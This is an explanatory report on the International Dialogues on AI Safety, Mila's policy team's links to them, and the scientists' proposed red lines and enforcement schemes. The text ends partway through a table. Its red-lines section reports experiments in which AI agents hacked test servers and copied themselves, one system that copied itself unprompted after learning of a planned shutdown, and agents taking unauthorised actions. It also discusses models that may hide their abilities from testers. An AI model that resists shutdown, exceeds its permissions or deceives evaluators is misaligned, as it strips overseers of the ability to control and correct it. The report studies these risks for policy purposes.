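# Mila's Policy, Safety and Global Affairs team and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

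## Who runs the dialogues, and what part does Mila's policy team play?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings where scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and try to agree on what governments and AI developers should do about them. Five have taken place, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026. Each time, the participants drafted a consensus statement together, signed it as individuals and published it. The statements do not bind governments. They cover dangers such as AI systems that help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

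Two people connect the dialogues to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, is one of the four scientists who convened the first meeting. Benjamin Prud'homme, the vice-president in charge of Mila's Policy, Safety and Global Affairs team (the policy team), signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Other institutions organised the dialogues, and there is very little public information about any other part the policy team may have had in them.

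### Mila's policy team

Prud'homme leads Mila's work on AI governance and public policy, AI literacy and responsible AI, according to *Benjamin Prud'Homme*, a profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He also oversees a portfolio of applied "AI for Good" projects. He is a lawyer who joined the Quebec Bar in 2013 and later advised Canada's foreign minister on human rights and multilateral relations.

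Much of Mila's policy work connects researchers with officials. Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion* describes a programme with the Canadian research organisation CIFAR that puts policymakers in touch with AI scientists, and a January 2025 workshop on how the United Nations should design its new scientific panel on AI. It also presents a proposal that would let Britain and Canada rely on each other's evaluations of AI systems. Prud'homme gave opening and closing remarks at Mila's first AI policy conference in January 2026, where sessions covered chatbots and young people's mental health, AI in public administration, and critical minerals. Extreme risk is a small part of this agenda. The UN workshop is closest to IDAIS's concerns because it was also about getting independent scientific advice to many governments at once.

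Mila uses different names for the team. Its French-language profile *Benjamin Prud'homme* includes public policy, safety ("sécurité") and global affairs in his title, and so does his OECD profile. The programme of the January 2026 conference lists him once as vice-president for "Public Policy and Global Affairs" and twice for "Policy and Global Affairs". Neither profile is dated, so readers cannot tell from them whether Mila recently added "Safety" to the name or dropped it.

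### Conveners, organisers and money

The four conveners in 2023, two from North American institutions and two from Chinese ones, were Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Yao, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

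FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, handled the practical work. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI wrote that it had "organized and facilitated" the first meeting in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British foundation that hosts frank conversations across political divides.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped FAR.AI develop that meeting, went on to found the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the nonprofit that has run the series since. Heide had studied Chinese technology policy and was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain. SAIF began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI. It had no legal status of its own, so FAR.AI, an established charity, received its funding and took legal responsibility for it.

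FAR.AI gives two dates for its separation from SAIF. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced on 1 May 2025 that SAIF now operated as an independent nonprofit, while *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the split to the latter half of 2024. The two dates are probably compatible, because the 2025 notice describes a transition that started when SAIF obtained US charitable status and took some time to finish. The organisations remain close. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity and signed each of the first four statements. SAIF's work has also expanded beyond the dialogues. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* lists research on AI governance, advice to other nonprofits and smaller workshops.

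The clearest evidence on funding is the Packard Foundation's grants record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The foundation gave SAIF $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months. IDAIS states on its site that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, but it names no donors there, so it is unclear what share of the cost Packard covers.

The organisers refuse company money, but people from AI companies still take part. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

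### An unofficial channel

Diplomats call this kind of exchange Track II diplomacy, meaning talks on matters of state between people who may know ministers well but do not officially represent their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) sets out how such talks might work for AI. Heide is the SAIF co-founder, and the paper came out on 31 October 2023, the day the organisers released the Ditchley statement.

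The dialogues' main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 onwards to discuss controlling nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging, but it is also a good reason to care who funds IDAIS. The conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

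Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Guest and colleagues expected something similar of Chinese participants in AI dialogues and cautioned that it might limit what those participants can say. If so, a joint statement includes only what everyone present was able to sign, and may leave out views that some of them hold.

The paper recommends joint inquiry over bargaining, with working groups when the main group is stuck. It also recommends the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they heard but not reveal who said it. It suggests publishing a summary and possibly an incomplete list of attendees. This was general advice, not a set of rules for IDAIS, and IDAIS's practice matches it only in part. IDAIS publishes its agreed texts with long lists of signatories (19 people for Ditchley and 32 for Shanghai). The paper also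 suggests meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but two of the five IDAIS meetings were in China and two were in Britain.

"Track II" also doesn't quite fit IDAIS. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed the Venice statement. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed both the Beijing and Venice statements. Guest and colleagues use "track 1.5" for meetings where officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts, and parts of IDAIS look more like that.

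### From discussion to statement

According to the organisers, the scientists at the Beijing meeting spent the first day presenting their AI safety research agendas and discussing possible forms of regulation, and they ended the discussion by agreeing on a statement. On the second day they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs.

The Venice meeting lasted three days and followed a similar order. It opened with sessions on early-warning thresholds (levels of capability at which a model needs stricter checks), national AI safety institutes, and verification (ways for a state or auditor to check that claims about an AI system are true). The participants turned these discussions into a statement. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that they only then presented it to policy experts, including former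 heads of state, who had joined for the latter part of the programme.

In Shanghai, the scientists again held their technical discussions before meeting senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The London meeting may have differed. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days in which the participants drafted and signed their text, and mentions no session with officials.

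Drafting before the officials arrive lets the scientists settle their own view without negotiating it with a government. The published accounts omit who writes the first version and how the group resolves disputes over wording, the details that would matter most for judging anyone's contribution.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts | Subject | Bengio signed | Prud'homme signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
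| Ditchley (also "IDAIS-Oxford") | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Joint action on risks from advanced AI | Yes | No |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | SAIF, then a FAR.AI project | Red lines for AI development | Yes | No |
| Venice | 5–8 or 6–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good | Yes | Yes |
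| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and human control | Yes | Yes |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yes | Unconfirmed |

IDAIS gives 31 October for Ditchley, but that is the date of the press release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which puts the meeting "earlier this month". The more exact dates come from a footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. For Venice, IDAIS gives 5–8 September and FAR.AI gives 6–8 September. Both describe a three-day event, which fits FAR.AI's dates better. The London dates come from Tsinghua AIR's Chinese-language *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*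 (2026).

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the first meeting at Bletchley Park. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, shortly before Bletchley Park hosted the British government's AI Safety Summit. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so readers could easily take its version for an insider's account.

### How far the evidence for Mila's role goes

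Bengio convened the first meeting and signed all five statements, and FAR.AI lists him as a convener of the Venice meeting too. His signatures don't prove that he attended every meeting. He signed the Shanghai statement, but he is not among the several prominent people IDAIS names as having gathered there.

The same caution applies to Prud'homme's signatures. The evidence that Prud'homme signed the Shanghai statement comes from a mirror copy of the organisers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which has full lists for the first four meetings. An earlier version on FAR.AI's site marks only one person, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, as a Shanghai signatory. That version must be incomplete, because a consensus statement has more than one signatory, so it is weak evidence against the fuller list. Both versions list Prud'homme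 as a Venice signatory.

The full lists give a post and an institution for most signatories. They give neither for Prud'homme, so they don't show the connection to Mila.

Signing a statement also doesn't show that someone helped draft it. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement, but she joined the meeting on its second day, when the scientists presented the statement to policymakers. The signatory lists therefore don't show whether Prud'homme helped draft the text or endorsed what others had written.

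The policy team also has an administrative link to Bengio, an IDAIS convener. Mila's staff profile of Cassidy MacNeil, the senior assistant and operations lead of his office, places her under "Public Policy and Global Affairs", so at least one person who runs his office belongs, on paper, to the policy team. Neither Mila's staff profiles nor the organisers' accounts of the meetings indicate that the team handles Bengio's IDAIS business. The organisers credit Mila with no part in hosting, facilitating or drafting at any of the five meetings, and Prud'homme's biography lists his roles at the OECD, the UN and UNESCO but doesn't mention IDAIS.

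### The same people in an official project

The biography does mention the International AI Safety Report, where the team has a named role. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the report, which Bengio chairs, as a regular review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The secretariat for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has nine people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five from Mila, including Prud'homme and MacNeil.

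All four IDAIS conveners have a role in the project. Yao, Russell and Zhang are among the 24 senior advisers, who review drafts. So is Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Bengio, Prud'homme and Robert Trager also co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing on the intergovernmental AI summits. Trager directs the Oxford initiative that co-hosted the London dialogue three months before the briefing was published.

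More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of the Report's expert advisory panel, and the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. IDAIS has no such mandate and exists largely to make recommendations. Scientists involved in both can therefore summarise the evidence for governments in the Report and recommend how governments should respond through IDAIS.

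It also means that agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. It is hard to say how much weaker, because the Report draws on a far wider group. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, who signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

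## Which red lines did the scientists propose, and could they be enforced?

At Ditchley, the scientists asked governments to set red lines for AI behaviours and capabilities that would be off limits to every developer, but they did not specify what those red lines should be. Five months later, in Beijing, they named five: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and deception of the people who check an AI system. In Shanghai in 2025 they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

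Regulators could not enforce the Beijing list as it stands, because it relies on words such as "unduly" and "substantially" without giving a way to measure them. Replication is the easiest of the five red lines to test, and several research groups have tested it. By 2026, some AI systems could, when told to, break into a poorly defended computer and install and run a working AI model there.

### Ditchley: a penalty without a list

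In the Ditchley statement, which CHAI published, the only penalty for crossing a red line is immediate shutdown of the AI system and all its copies. Governments would cooperate to make sure they could carry out the shutdown. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. Stuart Russell said that developers who can't do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

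Much of the statement concerns gathering information, because governments can only shut down systems they know about. Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold would have to register it, including open-source copies and modified versions. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security and the safety of its models.

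This plan is weakest for open-source models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download them and run the model privately, so registration would cover only the copies whose owners report them. A system that could copy itself onto other people's computers would create the same problem even if nobody chose to publish it. That is a good reason to forbid replication, which the scientists put first on their list in Beijing.

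### The five Beijing lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes its list of red lines as incomplete and promises to build on it at later dialogues.

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | What a regulator would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | Who can approve, and how much one approval covers |
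| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | How much power is undue |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | What to compare the AI's help with |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
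| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | How often is "consistently" |

The replication line forbids only what people have not approved. A company may let a model run in thousands of copies on its own servers, or help design its successor, as long as staff agree. Some exception is necessary, but the statement leaves open who can give approval and whether a company could approve an automated research programme once and then let its models build several generations of successors. If anyone can give approval, a criminal who orders an AI system to spread across the internet has approved its copying. The word "assistance" adds ambiguity, since a system that needs no help to copy itself arguably has the forbidden ability even when its owner approves.

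Power seeking is harder to define, because almost any useful AI agent needs some access to accounts, money or computers. A regulator might do better to ask whether the agent exceeded its permissions. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled cyber evaluations. Testers can count such actions because someone set the permissions beforehand, but whether any of the 19 increased an agent's power "unduly" is a matter of opinion.

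Testing the red line on weapons requires a baseline for "substantially". A tester could compare people who use the AI system with people who have only a search engine and textbooks, but the result would depend on their expertise, since a novice may gain a lot from advice that a trained biologist doesn't need. The reference to the weapons conventions is also odd, because those treaties bind states. The scientists presumably meant that AI systems should not help anyone do what the treaties prohibit.

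Putting a figure on "serious" losses would fairly easily make the cyberattack red line more precise. But the line covers only attacks that an AI system carries out by itself. Tsinghua University reported that in London in 2026 the scientists stressed the danger that AI would give people with little technical skill some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Someone who directs the AI at every step might cause just as much damage without the system crossing the line.

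The deception line covers only deception about the other four lines, so a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not cross it. It protects the other four because testing works only if a model shows what it can do. If a model can hide its ability to replicate, a reassuring result on a replication test is no evidence that it can't. The word "consistently" in the line therefore looks too lenient, because a model may need to mislead its testers only once, just before release.

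The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, while the one on power seeking prohibits actions. Developers can test for abilities before release, but they can't observe everything a system will later do. Banning abilities has a serious drawback, though, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), obscures the difference by describing the proposal as a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, seek power or deceive their creators. It also leaves out the exception for human approval.

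### Beijing's plan for enforcement

The Beijing signatories wanted countries to immediately start registering models and training runs above a threshold of capability or compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Ditchley's threshold was based on capability alone. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a compute threshold could let a government learn about a powerful model before it exists.

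National regulators would then adopt globally aligned rules to stop systems crossing the lines. An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing it. This would give a strong incentive to countries whose AI companies sell mostly abroad. The incentive would be weaker for the United States and China, which have large markets of their own and are home to most of the leading developers. The scheme also couldn't work without them, because a country that failed the audit would lose little if the largest markets stayed open to it.

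Many other countries would also need to change their approach. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), their AI governance fits poorly with the international debate on red lines. That debate is mostly about making developers show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a particular dangerous capability.

Under the Beijing statement, developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance with rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists repeated this demand in Venice, where they referred to the Beijing lines.

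Proofs are a long way off for today's models. Andrew Yao told Jin (2025) in an interview, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. That leaves experiments, which are much better at showing that a system can do something than that it can't, because a system that fails a test may succeed with different instructions or better tools.

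The scientists also wanted far more money for safety research. At Ditchley they called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion. They repeated the demand in Beijing. The demand fits the rest of their plan, which depends on tests and guarantees that researchers still have to invent. But the scientists did not explain in either statement why the share should be a third or what spending would count. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its sales, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling work it already does.

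In July 2024, a speaker at a Shanghai forum held by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, also called for clear red lines but suggested giving a lower share of AI research and development, 10%, to safety and security.

### What changed in Shanghai

The Shanghai statement describes loss of control as a problem that has already begun to appear, saying that some current AI systems have both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so this is a participant's reading, but it is supported by the Ditchley text, which warned that "future" systems might escape human control.

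IDAIS (2025) summarises three demands:

- Developers should have to test their advanced models rigorously, including by trying to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after release.
- Countries should agree on verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to finished ones.

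Dawn Song, who signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements, had argued for safe design at Concordia AI's 2024 forum. She said existing safety methods are fragile when someone deliberately attacks them, and favoured systems with provable guarantees. A wider public campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, later supported the demand for verifiable lines too.

The Shanghai red lines are about actions, while most of the Beijing ones were about abilities. Restricting actions is more realistic if some systems already have the abilities in question, but compliance is harder to check in advance because no developer can run enough tests to show that a system will never do something it is able to do. Monitoring after release would have to detect what the tests missed, which might be too late for a system that copies itself.

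### Have AI systems crossed the replication line?

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to report that AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes two systems, built on openly available models from Meta and Alibaba, that could copy themselves.

In their larger follow-up experiment, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models, giving each ten attempts. They connected each model to software that let it plan and type commands, gave it login details for a separate computing environment, and told it to replicate itself there, without explaining how. The system had to work out which of its own files to move, install missing software, and start both the model and the program that controls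 it. An attempt succeeded only if the copy ran and responded to messages.

Eleven of the 32 systems did it at least once. The best two, which had 123 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), succeeded in seven out of ten attempts. A model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in three out of ten. The smaller models' success is a problem for a registration scheme based on compute, because smaller models generally take less compute to train.

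The team used openly available models because a system that relies on a company's server cannot make an independent copy of itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested their own, generally stronger models on parts of the replication task and reported that the models could complete few of them. Pan and colleagues suspected that those tests had understated the models' abilities, but the companies had not published enough detail to confirm this. Outsiders who rely on developers' own experiments therefore can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or was poorly tested.

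Whether the 11 systems crossed the Beijing line depends on how one reads it. The researchers approved the copying and helped by providing a destination and login details, but the systems did all the technical work themselves. In another scenario, a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, and in at least some runs it copied itself without being told to. That is much closer to what the scientists wanted to forbid, although it happened in an environment the researchers had built for the purpose. Xudong Pan, one of the study's two lead authors, later signed the Shanghai statement.

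In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents no login details and told them to break into a test server and install a working model on it. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% of runs for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

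The Anthropic and OpenAI models installed an openly available model from Alibaba's Qwen family rather than copies of themselves. Their own weights sit on company servers, so to replicate they would also have to steal those weights, which the experiment did not test. Some Qwen models did copy themselves, the most successful in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine. Nobody intervened after the first instruction.

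The targets were easy, each with one simple security flaw and no active defences, and the agents were following instructions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a system would spread without being told to, or how far it would get against well-protected computers. It does raise doubts about the Ditchley penalty. Shutting down "all copies" is simple while they run in one company's data centre, but once a system has spread itself, a government would have to find every machine it had reached.

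Two leading developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their own rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer blocks a release. Most leading developers evaluate new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But these evaluations are a weak red line if a company has not committed to act on the results.

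Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they graded 19 studies on how well their experiments supported their conclusions. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is, and covers only models available up to mid-2025, before the sharp rise that Air and colleagues measured. The newer results make the capability hard to doubt, at least against weak targets.

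### Improvement and deception

It is harder to say where systems stand on self-improvement, because the Beijing red line covers several activities, including making new AI systems. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce and evolve, improving over generations through selection, and that leading large models can write such self-replicating programs. But he judged that it is technically and economically infeasible, for now, for a large model to reproduce by training a new one on its own output.

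Hintze's conclusion applies to one route, and a model that helps a company's engineers design and train its successor takes another. The Beijing line permits this second route if people approve and assist, but the worry is how much control their approval gives them. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who had briefed the country's Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond people's ability to predict or control them. By then, people might still be approving each step but understand little of what they were approving.

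Uuk and colleagues found that several independent experiments had produced deception, but they rated the evidence only "weakly plausible", largely because the settings were artificial.

### Are the lines too vague to enforce?

The Beijing signatories asked for methods to make the red lines measurable before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. On this view, researchers would use the list to decide what to measure first, and enforcement would come later.

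Pan and colleagues concluded that models may have been able to copy themselves as early as June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting, but Fudan did not publish its first results on replication until that December.

Still, later work shows that at least one of the lines can be turned into a test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue, and Concordia AI have developed a risk framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for areas including self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The accompanying report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. In one test, the agent has to balance a workload across machines. In another, an automated process keeps scaling down services to free up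 resources. Tests like these could show whether an agent copies itself without being told to.

The definitions do not quite match the Beijing line. If an owner orders a system to copy itself and then leaves, the copying meets the laboratory's definition because it is unsupervised. It would also count as a success in the Fudan experiment, where permission made no difference. But it may not cross the Beijing line, because the owner approved it. Regulators would have to settle this before they could penalise anyone. Power seeking is further from a workable test, because a tester would first have to decide how much power an AI system ought to have.

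Better definitions won't remove every difficulty. Uuk and colleagues point out that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous capabilities may be impossible to run responsibly. Nobody should release an AI system onto the internet to see whether it would spread, for example. Regulators will therefore have to act on laboratory evidence, and they would be prudent to intervene well before a system reaches a red line. The early-warning thresholds that the scientists discussed in Venice are meant for this purpose.

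## What follows from calling AI safety a global public good?

If AI safety is a global public good, every country benefits from safety work that others pay for, so each has a reason to do too little. The Venice signatories therefore wanted agreements that states can check. They proposed shared emergency plans, stricter proof of safety for the most capable models, and international funds for research on safety and verification. Rival states could probably develop verification methods and common safety standards together without revealing much to each other, but sharing tests of the most dangerous capabilities would be riskier.

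In London in April 2026, the scientists focused on cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. By early December, several governments had reported attacks by AI agents, but most of the public evidence showed familiar techniques used faster and against more targets.

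### The temptation to let others pay

IDAIS (2023) used the phrase "global public good" in the Ditchley statement, where the scientists called for public and private investment in safety and wide sharing of the results. Economists use the term for things that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep to themselves. Safety research mostly fits this definition. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a paper on training data, points out that any number of people can benefit from safe AI systems. It also argues that developers have an incentive to wait for others to produce the data that makes models safer.

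To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a safety programme costs one state 6 and brings a benefit of 4 each to that state and one other.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | Each gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| A does not pay | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 2 better off by not paying. B faces the same choice, so both may get 0 when each could have had 2. For this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety may be underfunded by default, and suggests an international research project that states would support jointly.

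A penalty can change the result. If a state that doesn't pay loses 3 in trade, paying becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. But this works only if cheating is caught more than two times in three.

The numbers also depend on the kind of safety work. A country with a large AI industry might gain 7 from its own programme, and would then pay the 6 even if nobody else did. Or safety might depend on the least careful developer, and each state would gain 8 only if both paid. Neither state would then gain by cheating, but a state that paid alone would lose 6, so each would want good evidence that the other was paying. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the public-good framework helps with advanced AI. Those fields differ in the same way, since every country's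 emissions add to global warming, while one badly run reactor can harm many countries.

### The three Venice proposals

The Venice participants focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they proposed that each state give an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory, and that these authorities draw up a global contingency plan together. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

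Their emergency preparedness proposal would create an international body where the national authorities meet. The body would ensure that every member adopts a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure by developers and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance that should trigger a response). Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Later, the body could set standards for verification, and members could require compliance for access to their markets. States can agree to much of this without agreeing on when very advanced AI will arrive, which makes it the easiest of the proposals to start on. The news site Futurism noted that the signatories left open whether the body would be part of the United Nations. That choice would affect who belongs to the body and who could block its decisions.

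The safety assurance framework would have developers test each model against early-warning thresholds. A model below the thresholds would need only limited further checks. For a model above them, the developer would have to write a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The safety case would also cover the company's incentives and lines of responsibility. Independent auditors would need enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. After release, automated checks would keep testing whether the assumptions in the safety case held, and would shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions it was designed for.

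The signatories were less clear about when a developer needs approval. In their summary, they ask for a safety case before release, but a later passage would let states require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training as well. The earlier check is safer because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or people could lose control of it, before release.

National rules could differ, but the signatories wanted states to recognise each other's frameworks. Mila has proposed a small version of this, in which Britain and Canada would rely on each other's AI evaluations.

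Finally, the signatories proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. That is vaguer than the third they had asked developers for at Ditchley. The funds would pay for ways to check a developer's test results and safeguards without exposing its secrets. Eventually, states might use similar methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The methods listed were independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted many governments and philanthropists to provide the money, to keep the research independent. But elsewhere they included corporations among those who should make it possible, without explaining how researchers would stay independent of companies that helped to pay them.

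### One red line from start to finish

To enforce the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, states might apply the Venice framework to a new model as follows:

1. The regulator chooses a test that a model would pass well before it could do serious damage, such as taking over a simulated company network without help.
2. If the model passes, the developer writes a safety case. It might estimate how often people can get around the model's refusals, who will have access, and how quickly staff would notice misuse.
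3. Auditors repeat some of the tests and inspect the company's records. The regulator forbids release until independent experts approve the safety case.
4. After release, monitoring software watches for signs that the safety case was wrong, such as the model scanning networks that its user has no permission to test.
5. Another state checks that the reported test results are real and that the safeguards are running, ideally without seeing the model itself.

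Suitable tests already exist. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking range, a practice environment for attacks, with no planted flaw to help them. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats this as a turning point. But a regulator who used the hardest available test as an early-warning threshold would get the warning late. Success rates in the hack-and-replicate experiment described earlier rose steeply within months, so regulators need to set thresholds far below the red line.

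The safety case raises a more basic problem, because the Beijing line forbids the ability to carry out serious attacks, and limiting who can use a model doesn't remove that ability. Either the developer would have to remove it, though defenders want it too, or the regulator would have to accept good safeguards as enough. In London the scientists effectively accepted safeguards by asking for access controls on the models with the most advanced hacking capabilities. Access controls aren't an option for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

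It's also unclear where the numbers in a safety case would come from. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

### Can states keep safety apart from their rivalry?

The Venice signatories asked states to cooperate on AI safety and keep that cooperation separate from their competition over capabilities. But work on safety and work on capabilities overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a safety technique that also makes models perform better.

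*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), the most direct examination of the Venice request, gives this example. The paper has ties to the dialogues, as two of its authors worked at SAIF and Bengio is a co-author. Its acknowledgements also thank Prud'homme for comments. This is one of the few public signs that Prud'homme contributed to research on the dialogues' subjects, although it doesn't show any work on the dialogues themselves.

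The paper considers four dangers of joint research: advancing AI capabilities everywhere, helping a rival catch up, revealing secrets, and giving a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area of joint work | What rivals could gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
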